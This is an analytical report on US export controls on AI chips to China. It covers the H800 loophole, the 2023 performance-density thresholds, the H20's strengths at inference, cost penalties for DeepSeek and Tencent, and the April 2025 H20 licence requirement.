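Many commentators in both countries took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Some also concluded that a leading AI developer doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Allen told the committee that aspects of the claim of failure had "some merit", but that the conclusion about chips was wrong.

He attributes this to the H800 being barely restricted. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, describes how this came about. Officials expected the October 2022 rule to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. They did not realise that Nvidia could change chips after making them. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off defective parts. Nvidia used these fuses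 to slow the links on finished A100s. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though not all were of AI chips.

The technical evidence supports Allen on this point. A penalty below 1.2 is small for a rule that was meant to keep China several years behind. Buyers also seem to have considered it small, since CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale. So the October 2022 rule failed to make training much more expensive for companies that could get H800s. DeepSeek's run can't show whether the stricter October 2023 rule failed, because it used chips that the earlier rule had allowed.

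The CSIS report and Allen's Senate testimony of December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cite a much higher estimate of the penalty. Both attribute to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, the claim that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power because they must use H800s instead of H100s. The numbers match a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In it, Liang estimated that China's best developers needed twice the computing power because of weaker model structures and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If this interview is Allen's source, the figure has nothing to do with the H800. The slower link could not cause a fourfold penalty anyway, since even a job that spent all its time waiting for NVLink would take only 2.25 times as long.

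#### Was engineering the real cost?

Another reading is that DeepSeek used extra engineering time to make up for the weaker chip. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2025 that all of DeepSeek's design decisions make sense only for a company limited to H800s. He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and done much less to save bandwidth.

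That is true of some of the work, such as training without tensor parallelism. But the routing limit and much of the overlap address the network between servers, which would have been just as slow with H100s. FP8 arithmetic and the mixture-of-experts design save money on either chip. CSIS points out that every leading developer was already working on efficiency, and that DeepSeek's gains fit the existing trend.

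DeepSeek has not said how much the extra engineering cost, but its effect on the penalty depends mainly on how many chips it is spread over. If ten engineers paid $1.3 million each spent a full year working only on the slower link, their $13 million in pay would be more than twice the cost of the final training run, but less than 1% of the $1.6 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates for servers. A small company with a few hundred H800s would find that expense much harder to justify. DeepSeek later published its communication software for anyone to use, which spared other H800 owners some of the work.

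#### Did DeepSeek secretly use H100s?

If DeepSeek had trained V3 on smuggled H100s, its results would be weak evidence of what the H800 can do. Allen noted that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide this, because the H100 was never legal to sell in China. SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the leaders of the House select committee on China wrote to Nvidia in April 2025 with concerns about DeepSeek's possible use of Nvidia chips.

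Thompson took the heavy optimisation as a sign that DeepSeek used H800s. The NVLink measurements are better evidence, since much of that optimisation would also help on H100s. The measured 160 gigabytes a second is the speed expected of an H800 and well under half of what an H100's link should carry in one direction. Allen accepts that a model as good as V3 can be trained on H800s alone. It remains unclear whether DeepSeek used H100s for its experiments or for R1, though some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on them.

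#### The number of chips

The controls may have hurt DeepSeek more by limiting how many chips it could buy. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". In the 2024 interview Liang said money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Two years later he reportedly told investors that computing power explained all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications, according to minutes described in Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes.

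After R1 made it popular, DeepSeek also had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks DeepSeek probably ran out of computing capacity. Either way, one cheap training run does not show that a company can do without large numbers of chips, because it also needs chips to run experiments and serve users.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without any controls. Allen argued in December 2025 that without them, the first cluster of a million AI chips might have been built in China. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the controls, expects that lifting them would make chips much cheaper for Chinese companies and more expensive for American ones until prices evened out. Both arguments depend on how many chips Nvidia could have supplied and how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, and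 DeepSeek's training records don't show either.

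## The October 2023 rule: arithmetic and silicon area replace link speed

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test that Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 to pass. The new test was based on a chip's arithmetic speed and the area of silicon used to achieve that speed.

### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that "certain additional ICs" (integrated circuits) offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it had restricted in 2022. The bureau didn't name the A800 or the H800 in this explanation, but it almost certainly meant them.

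The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave few technical details. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effects. Looking back, CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concluded that BIS had overrated link speed as a bottleneck and had not foreseen how easily manufacturers could design around the limit on it. DeepSeek's later results with the H800 support that view.

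In the rule's response to a public comment, BIS wrote that it "retains" the link-speed parameter, but the rule's legal definition of a restricted chip no longer includes it. The response looks like a drafting error.

### The new thresholds

BIS created two tiers for data-centre chips. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's two conditions.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
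|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, normally refused |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

For a lower-tier chip, the exporter notifies BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can proceed or needs a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply.

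Other chips, such as those for gaming, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, whatever their density, and needed only the advance notice if it was 4,800 or higher. A company could not claim the exemption for a chip it had designed or marketed for data centres. According to CSET, officials would look for features such as a high-bandwidth connector and read the company's press releases and data sheets.

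### Why the rule counts silicon area

Suppose BIS had dropped the interconnect test and kept only the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia could then have divided the H100 design into four small processors, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sold them in China without a licence. If each cost a quarter as much as an H100 and drew a quarter of the power, IFP's cost shares from the first section would give a training penalty of:

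4 × (0.71 × 0.25 + 0.19 + 0.10 × 0.25) = 1.57

Nearly all of the extra cost is networking, because the buyer has to connect four times as many chips. The actual extra cost might be lower because smaller chips are less likely to be defective, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note.

The density test blocks this plan. Each quarter of an H100 keeps the whole chip's density of 19.4, more than three times the limit. Nvidia would have to keep each piece below a TPP of 1,600, and a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100. The same formula then gives a penalty of 2.71, which is probably too high because nobody would pay for a full-speed network connection for such a small chip. Mounting the pieces together doesn't help because, as CSET explains, BIS counts all the chips on a circuit board together.

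BIS could have reduced the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip. CSET thinks officials wanted a limit near that level but did not want to restrict old data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates old designs from new ones. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, for a density of about 2.5. BIS left it unrestricted. The L4, from 2023, has almost the same TPP on about 295 square millimetres. Its density is about 6.6, which puts it in the upper tier.

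A company can also pass the density test by keeping a chip large and slowing its arithmetic. A processor the size of the H100 could be sold with a TPP just under 4,800 if the seller notified BIS and BIS did not object, or with a TPP just under 2,400 without notice. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2,400 limit.

### Where Nvidia's chips fell, and the RTX 4090D

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
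|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence, normally refused |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence, normally refused |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Advance notice |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Unrestricted |

The A100 only slightly exceeds both upper-tier limits. The H800 has more than three times the permitted TPP and density, so Nvidia could not have brought it under the limits with a small adjustment.

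The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming chip at the time, performs 660.6 trillion operations a second in FP8, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 14,592 arithmetic cores instead of 16,384. At the same clock speed, that reduces the TPP by 11%, to 4,707. A data-centre chip with the 4090D's density would still have needed a licence, but for a gaming chip only the 4,800 limit mattered.

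Nvidia cut slightly more cores than it had to. They come in groups of 128, and two more groups would have brought the TPP to about 4,790, still under the limit. The card launched in China at 12,999 yuan, the same launch price as the RTX 4090, so a buyer paid about 12% more for the same arithmetic. The memory was equally fast, so generating text on a single card should have cost almost the same.

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in large-scale training, but people in China did use them for AI. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) explain in *Whack-a-Chip* that Nvidia's software stops RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, which slows any job that needs several of them. The hardware supports direct exchange, and in 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp published modified software that removed the block. The distinction between gaming and data-centre chips therefore depended partly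 on a removable software lock.

### Memory, which BIS did not limit

The rule did not limit memory bandwidth or capacity. A company could slow a chip's arithmetic until the chip passed, then attach as much fast memory as it liked. The extra memory would not affect the density figure, because that figure excludes memory stacks.

This gap mattered most for inference. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and the H100's memory would take 21 milliseconds to read the 70 billion 8-bit weights of the model in the first section, the same as the H100. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.5 milliseconds instead of 0.07, so a single user would not notice the difference. On these figures, the chip would begin to fall behind the H100 only when it served more than about 45 users with each reading of the weights. In training, it would be several times slower than an H100.

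BIS knew that AI chips typically use fast memory. In the same rule, it warned chip factories to investigate any customer's design that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But it treated the memory only as a sign that a chip might exceed the limit, not as part of the limit itself. BIS's main concern was training, which may explain the choice. It said it expanded the controls because the additional chips could train frontier AI models with military uses.

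Outside analysts saw the problem before the rule officially took effect on 17 November. On 9 November, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips designed to sit right at the TPP and density limits, and that one of them, the H20, would be over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The three analysts admitted they had at first believed the rule closed every loophole. When CSET analysed more than 100 chips that December, the main gap it expected BIS to address next was Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through cloud providers, rather than memory.

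CSIS later wrote that BIS had underestimated the importance of memory bandwidth in the early controls. BIS addressed this in December 2024 by banning sales of advanced HBM to China. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the ban did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell China a slow chip with fast memory.

### Stockpiling and Nvidia's lost orders

Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s, and for much of that time they expected the sales to end. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. Gupta and colleagues describe stockpiling as Chinese companies' usual response when they expect a new restriction. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips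 these companies stockpiled.

BIS responded to a complaint that the 2022 rule had come too suddenly by writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts and buy chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it planned to allow 30 days, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had been trying to ship some of its 2024 orders before the November deadline and might now have to cancel more than $5 billion of them.

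The lost sales hardly hurt Nvidia at first, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. China and the other affected countries had been contributing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2024, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage, but Nvidia's total data-centre revenue rose from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion.

The rule did not stop Chinese companies from using A800s and H800s they had already bought, so a company with enough H800s still faced a training penalty below 1.2 against the H100. The penalty rose for companies that needed to buy more chips.

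### How far the legal gap widened

Before the ban, a buyer in China could legally get an H800 with the same TPP as the H100, the best Nvidia chip then on sale elsewhere. The new rule widened the gap as follows:

| Best chip legally available in China | TPP | H100's TPP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| H800, before the ban | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Large chip just under the upper tier, if BIS allows the sale | just under 4,800 | 3.3 |
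| Large chip just under the lower tier | just under 2,400 | 6.6 |
| V100, an older chip that stayed legal | 2,000 | 7.9 |

On paper, the legal per-chip gap in arithmetic grew from nothing to between 3.3 and 6.6 times, depending on how BIS handled notifications. The higher figure is the better estimate for sales that did not need the government's consent. Del Sozzo and colleagues' results imply nearly the same change, a 6.7-fold increase. Measured against the B300, a much later chip, they put the gap at 3.54 times under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times under the limits of early 2025, which used the same TPP and density thresholds as the 2023 rule.

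For training, a lower chip price could offset only part of this. Networking makes up 19% of the cost of an H100 cluster, according to IFP. With 6.6 chips for every H100, networking alone would cost 6.6 × 0.19, or 1.25 times as much as the whole H100 cluster. The penalty would exceed 1.25 even if Nvidia gave the chips away, unless the buyer settled for a cheaper network. The rule did not require any gap for generating text.

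Buyers could still avoid part of the training penalty by using chips abroad. BIS made this harder by extending the licence requirement for upper-tier chips to 43 more countries. It also required a licence to sell them anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, so Tencent could no longer buy H100s through a subsidiary in Germany without one. But CSET noted that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American and other foreign cloud providers, which capped the penalty for those that did.

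## The H20: weak at training, strong at inference, 2024–2025

The H20 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip for China under the October 2023 rule. It uses the same Hopper design as the H100 but has 15% of its arithmetic speed. The rule did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia kept the links at full speed and gave the H20 slightly faster memory than the H100. Training therefore cost several times as much on H20s as on H100s, while generating text could cost less than half as much.

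### How the H20 fits under the limits

IFP gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 296 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 296 × 8, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling the chip in China. If the H20's processor has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with this TPP.

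| Specification | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed, trillion operations a second | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 119% |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| NVLink bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 900 | 900 | 100% |

Nvidia seems to have reduced the H20's computing speed in two ways. The chip has 41% fewer cores than the H100, according to an article from the technology site Wccftech that Gupta and colleagues cite. With 59% of the cores, it does the arithmetic that AI models use at only 15% of the H100's speed, so Nvidia presumably also slowed the remaining cores to about a quarter of their normal rate for this kind of work.

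### The cost of arithmetic and of memory speed

IFP estimates that an H20 cost $11,500. The H100's price varied between customers, so the calculations here assume $25,000 as an illustration. A unit of FP8 arithmetic then costs 3.1 times as much on the H20:

($11,500 ÷ 296) ÷ ($25,000 ÷ 1,979) = 3.1

A unit of memory bandwidth costs about 0.4 times as much:

($11,500 ÷ 4.0) ÷ ($25,000 ÷ 3.35) = 0.39

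The cost penalty is higher for a whole training cluster, because the buyer must connect 6.7 H20s for every H100. Based on IFP's cost shares from the first section, an H20 cluster would cost about 3.8 times as much as an equivalent H100 cluster if each H20 server draws half as much power as an H100 server, and 4.1 times as much if it draws the same. For text generation limited by memory speed, the same method gives about half the cost of using H100s.

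*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI developer StepFun, puts the rental price of the H20 at $0.80 an hour and that of the H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and memory speed, at $2. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on training AI agents, uses a cost for the H800 that is 2.85 times the H20's. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Chinese company Ant Group, lists hourly costs for five unnamed chips. One that matches the H20 costs 5.64 yuan, and another that matches the H100 and H800 costs 27.5 yuan.

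| Source of prices | H100 or H800 price ÷ H20 price | Relative cost of arithmetic on the H20 | Relative cost of memory bandwidth on the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed purchase price | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| StepFun | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| *RollArt* | 2.85 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| Ant Group | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.17 |

Ant's figures make the H20 look much better because they include a higher price for the H800. At about 7.25 yuan to the dollar, Ant's H20 costs $0.78 an hour, almost exactly StepFun's price. Its H800 costs about $3.80, nearly twice StepFun's price, probably because Nvidia could no longer sell the chip in China. The compute penalty depends on prices outside China, so a ratio based on the Chinese prices of scarce chips understates it.

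The same problem affects Ant's main result. Ant reports that training its Ling-Plus model on one trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on the H100-class chip and 5.08 million on weaker hardware, a saving of 20%. If a foreign competitor could rent the better chip for $2 an hour, it would pay about 3.35 million yuan for the same work. Ant's cheaper option would then cost about 1.5 times as much as the competitor's.

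By 2025 the best chips sold outside China were Blackwells, which put the H20 further behind in arithmetic. The H20 still offered cheap memory bandwidth. IFP's median cloud price for a B300 works out to $5.16 an hour for 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. At StepFun's price, the same bandwidth from H20s costs about 31% as much.

### When the H20 is better at inference

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that generating text for one user takes only one or two operations for every byte the chip reads. An H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and an H100 can perform 591. Memory speed therefore limits both chips at this task, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

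Serving more users with each reading of the weights changes this. For the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights from the first section, the figures are:

| Users served with each reading | Faster chip | Cost on the H20 ÷ cost on the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 37 | H20, by 19% | 0.39 |
| 44 | Equal | 0.46 |
| 96 | H100, by 2.2 times | 1.0 |
| 295 or more | H100, by 6.7 times | 3.1 |

These figures leave out the stored intermediate results, which take up memory and must be read separately for each user. After loading this model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for them and an H20 has 26. With long conversations, an H100 might run out of memory well before it reached 96 users. The H20 should therefore keep its cost advantage in more cases than the table shows.

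Patel and colleagues' claim that the H20 is over 20% faster than the H100 is plausible for the top row of the table. They made the claim before mass production, but the figure is close to the 19% difference in memory bandwidth. Venkat Somala's essay *Ban the H20* (2025), for the newsletter ChinaTalk, also mentions "low batch sizes" when describing the H20's advantage. IFP repeats the 20% figure for inference in general, which is too broad.

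One exception is reading the user's prompt, which depends on arithmetic. At the illustrative prices, reading the prompt costs 3.1 times as much on the H20 as on the H100, while generating the answer costs 0.39 times as much. A company that spends more than about 23% of its H100 inference budget on reading prompts would pay more if it moved all its inference to H20s. A service that summarises long documents could easily exceed that share.

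#### Why DeepSeek's model suits the H20 poorly

How well the H20 handles inference also depends on the model's design. When a language model generates a token, its attention mechanism uses stored intermediate results from the earlier text. Models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family store a lot of this data and do only about 32 operations per byte. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the data heavily but needs about 512 operations per byte. That is close to the 591 operations the H800 can do for each byte it reads from memory, and far above the H20's 74.

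StepFun calculated what this does to the cost of generating a million tokens:

| Model | Length of text, tokens | Cost on H800 | Cost on H20 | H20 ÷ H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,000 | $0.068 | $0.164 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32,000 | $0.211 | $0.496 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8,000 | $0.143 | $0.075 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32,000 | $0.535 | $0.206 | 0.4 |

These costs are theoretical minimums, because StepFun assumes that every chip runs at its peak, operators can fill large batches, and network traffic causes no delay. StepFun also had a reason to emphasise the differences, since it designed its model, Step-3, to run cheaply on several kinds of chip.

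Even so, the calculation weakens part of Somala's argument. He accepts that DeepSeek's compression makes arithmetic more important for short and medium texts, but says that memory limits speed again once texts are long enough. StepFun points out that attention performs the same number of operations per byte whatever the length of the text. On its figures, the H20's disadvantage with DeepSeek-V3 is as large at 32,000 tokens as at 8,000.

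Software can make up some of the difference. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) describes attention software for H20s running DeepSeek-R1. The software removes redundant calculations, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran 2.78 times as fast as FlashMLA, DeepSeek's own attention software. The speed-up applies to attention, not to the whole model.

The H20 also has a practical advantage for smaller operators. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, while one with eight H100s has only 640. A company that wanted its own copy of R1 could therefore run it on one H20 server, although a large provider would have got cheaper tokens from H800s.

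### Using both chips in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the results and trains the model on them. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the total time for models that reason at length. A developer with both H20s and H800s can generate the attempts on the H20s and train the model on the H800s.

*AReaL-Hex* (2025) compares the two chips' cost per token in this kind of work. The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generation, so the same output cost 0.37 times as much. The H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 at training. Both results are close to the illustrative 0.39 and 3.1 above, though they depend on the prices used.

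The paper also reports that five H20s could not match the training speed of one H800, and attributes this to the difficulty of using many chips at once. It treats five H20s as equal to one H800 in theory, but by the published specifications, matching one H800 takes 6.7 H20s. At least part of the shortfall therefore comes from using too few H20s, rather than from the difficulty of using them together.

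*StreamRL* (2025) tested the division of labour on a model with 7 billion weights. Moving generation to 32 H20s in a separate cloud cluster, while training stayed on H800s, produced 1.23 to 1.31 times as much work for the same hardware cost, which cut the cost of a given amount of work by 19% to 24%. The distance between the clusters hardly mattered because they only had to exchange the updated weights. Over a dedicated link, this took less than 2% of the time even for a model with 72 billion weights.

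The H20 can therefore make training cheaper for a company that already has better chips. Many large Chinese developers did, because they had stocked up on A800s and H800s before the 2023 ban.

### A million chips, and competition from Huawei

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia produced about 1 million H20s in 2024, out of 3.5 million Hopper chips. IFP adds about 460,000 for 2025, based on $5.25 billion of sales at $11,500 per chip.

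A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but nearly 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, so the size of China's supply depends heavily on what the chips are used for.

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. Their combined arithmetic speed would be about equal to that of Colossus, Elon Musk's Memphis cluster of about 200,000 H100-class chips. IFP called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, which is a comparison of chip counts, and acknowledged in a footnote that Colossus used H100-class chips.

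Not everyone in China could get H20s easily. Gupta and colleagues checked American and Chinese cloud providers in 2024 and found none that rented out H20s. Ant ranks the chip that matches the H20 as the least available of the five it used.

Nvidia's main Chinese competitor was Huawei's Ascend 910B. Patel and colleagues placed its performance between the A100's and the H100's, and said in 2023 that several of China's largest cloud companies were buying it. The weakest version of the 910B in StepFun's comparison performs 280 trillion FP16 operations a second, nearly twice as many as the H20, but has 40% of the H20's memory bandwidth.

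The 910B's price is poorly documented. StepFun found no published price and estimated $0.67 an hour from the price of the A800. On that estimate, a unit of arithmetic costs about 11% less on the 910B than on the H20, even when the H20 uses its faster 8-bit format, but a unit of memory bandwidth costs about twice as much. The most available chip on Ant's list, which may be a version of the 910B, does 16-bit arithmetic at half the H20's cost.

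If these estimates are roughly right, Huawei could compete with the H20 on price for training but not for generating text. Nvidia also had better software, which IFP considers a major reason its chips dominate the market. Huawei also could not make enough chips to replace the H20. Somala reports that Huawei planned to make 300,000 910Bs in 2025, less than a third of Nvidia's H20 output the year before.

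### Hunyuan-Large and the argument that chip controls are futile

In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion weights that uses 52 billion of them for each token. In *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent reports that the model scored 88.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

Gupta and colleagues argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained the model on H20s, and that this showed hardware-based controls are weak. They said better software lets developers train leading models on weaker chips. Their examples included the mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic, and software that splits a model efficiently across many chips. They also noted that the H20 has more memory than most H100s, so a developer needs fewer chips to hold a model.

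#### Did Tencent train it on H20s?

Tencent's paper describes the data, the design and the training schedule, but doesn't name the chips. Gupta and colleagues rely on a mention of H20s in the description Tencent published with the model's code. IFP points out that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training that needs far less computing.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the code, which uses Nvidia's communication software, a number format that Nvidia introduced with Ampere, and a form of direct data exchange that Nvidia allows only on data-centre chips. These features rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H800. Tencent may well have trained the whole model on H20s, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

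#### What the training would have cost

Tencent's paper gives a formula for training compute, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 52 billion active weights trained on 7 trillion tokens. If the chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak, the run takes 16.4 million chip-hours on H20s or 2.4 million on H100-class chips. At StepFun's rental prices, that costs $13.1 million on H20s or $4.9 million on H100-class chips.

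The penalty is 2.7, but the extra $8 million would hardly stop a company of Tencent's size. In that sense, Gupta and colleagues are right that the October 2023 rule could not prevent a rich company from training a good model. With 10,000 H20s, the run would take about 68 days.

Their broader conclusion is less convincing. The software techniques they list also work on H100s, so using them reduces the cost for everyone and leaves the penalty about the same. The penalty also matters more as models grow. For a training run 100 times as large, the extra cost would be about $800 million, and the developer would have to connect 6.7 times as many chips as with H100s.

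Gupta and colleagues also understate the gap between the chips, saying that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. They cite the Wccftech article, whose headline gives a 28% reduction, but the reduction is 85% for the arithmetic used in training.

#### Did Tencent build a banned supercomputer?

IFP used Hunyuan-Large to argue nearly the opposite. A separate US rule bans American chips from Chinese "supercomputers", which it defines as systems that perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily into that space. Training Hunyuan-Large on fewer chips would have taken four to nine months, so IFP thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster and broken the rule.

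That calculation uses the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia offers in place of full 32-bit arithmetic. In full 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches only 44 trillion, so Tencent could have used about 4,500 chips without reaching the limit. At 40% of peak, the run would then have taken about five months, and a company might accept that delay to stay within the law. The argument is stronger for the $16 billion order, since on IFP's figures the buyers would have had to split the chips among almost 500 separate clusters.

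### Should the United States sell inference chips to China?

IFP and Somala called for a ban on the H20 in early 2025, shortly before the government imposed a licence requirement. They argued mainly that inference had become part of developing AI. Reasoning models improve their answers by generating more text, developers use models to produce training data for other models, and reinforcement learning needs large amounts of generated text. Somala added that AI agents and automated research would further increase demand for inference.

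The experiments with H20s and H800s support this argument, showing Chinese developers using the H20 in training, where it helps them do more with their better chips.

Somala also argues against delay. Because memory speed improves slowly, he says, every H20 that China bought in the meantime would remain useful for inference for years. He thinks China's scattered clusters, many too small or disconnected to train leading models, would be good enough for inference.

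His estimate of China's potential is harder to accept. He suggests that a 30-fold efficiency advantage could let China do nearly twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. But American companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods, so the advantage won't make up for a lack of chips for long.

IFP also argues that making H20s took production capacity that Nvidia could have used for better chips for American buyers, since Nvidia could sell every chip it made. An H20 uses roughly as much advanced silicon as an H100 but delivers 15% of the arithmetic performance. Some H20s may not have displaced better chips, because Nvidia could have made them from processors with too many defects to become H100s.

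IFP proposed that BIS close the gap in the rules by either limiting memory bandwidth directly or restricting data-centre chips packaged with the high-bandwidth memory it already restricts when sold separately. Either rule could have covered the H20 despite its slow arithmetic.

Anton Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, written after the Trump administration had cleared the chip for export again, sets out the best case he could find for selling it. He argues that US controls had always aimed to stop China from developing frontier AI, and that American officials had told China they did not want to hold back its economy. China's AI strategy relies on using AI throughout the economy, which takes a lot of inference, so Chinese leaders would see a ban on inference chips as a sign that the US aim had changed.

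They might then respond with sabotage, start a state-run AI programme, tighten controls on rare materials, or even speed up plans to take Taiwan. Leicht admits he can't predict which, but he argues that a country that believes it is winning has little reason to provoke its rival. He also thinks selling H20s would keep Chinese companies using Nvidia's software and delay a fully Chinese alternative.

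This case is weakest in its distinction between developing AI and using it. Leicht says that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. Hunyuan-Large is possible evidence against that, and Chinese developers also had other chips. Leicht acknowledges that H20s could free better chips for training, but he replies that limiting China's total computing power would amount to limiting its economy. That argument about how China would react may be true, but it doesn't make the H20 any less useful for developing AI.

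He discusses a compromise in which Chinese companies would rent H20s in data centres abroad. Nvidia would still make money and the chips would stay outside China, but he doubts that Chinese leaders would want to run their economy on computers that another country could switch off.

Leicht's own strongest objection to selling the H20 is about exports. The administration wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American technology, but if Chinese companies used H20s at home, Huawei would have more chips to sell abroad in competition with Nvidia. Partly for this reason, he remained unsure whether the sales were a good idea.

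## The April 2025 ban on the H20 and what Chinese buyers could use instead

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day in a filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia could still apply for licences, but Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* noted that it was unclear whether the government would grant any.

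### What the government's letter covered

According to Nvidia's report for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, the requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries, so a Chinese company could not legally avoid it by buying H20s through a foreign subsidiary.

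Nvidia had kept the H20's memory bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth at full strength because the October 2023 rule ignored them. Read literally, the new requirement applied to any chip with at least 4.0 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth or 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, however slow its arithmetic. It also covered a "combination" of the two, but Nvidia did not explain how the government would judge one. Nvidia therefore could not have counted on being allowed to sell a replacement chip just below both figures, such as one with 3.9 terabytes and 890 gigabytes a second.

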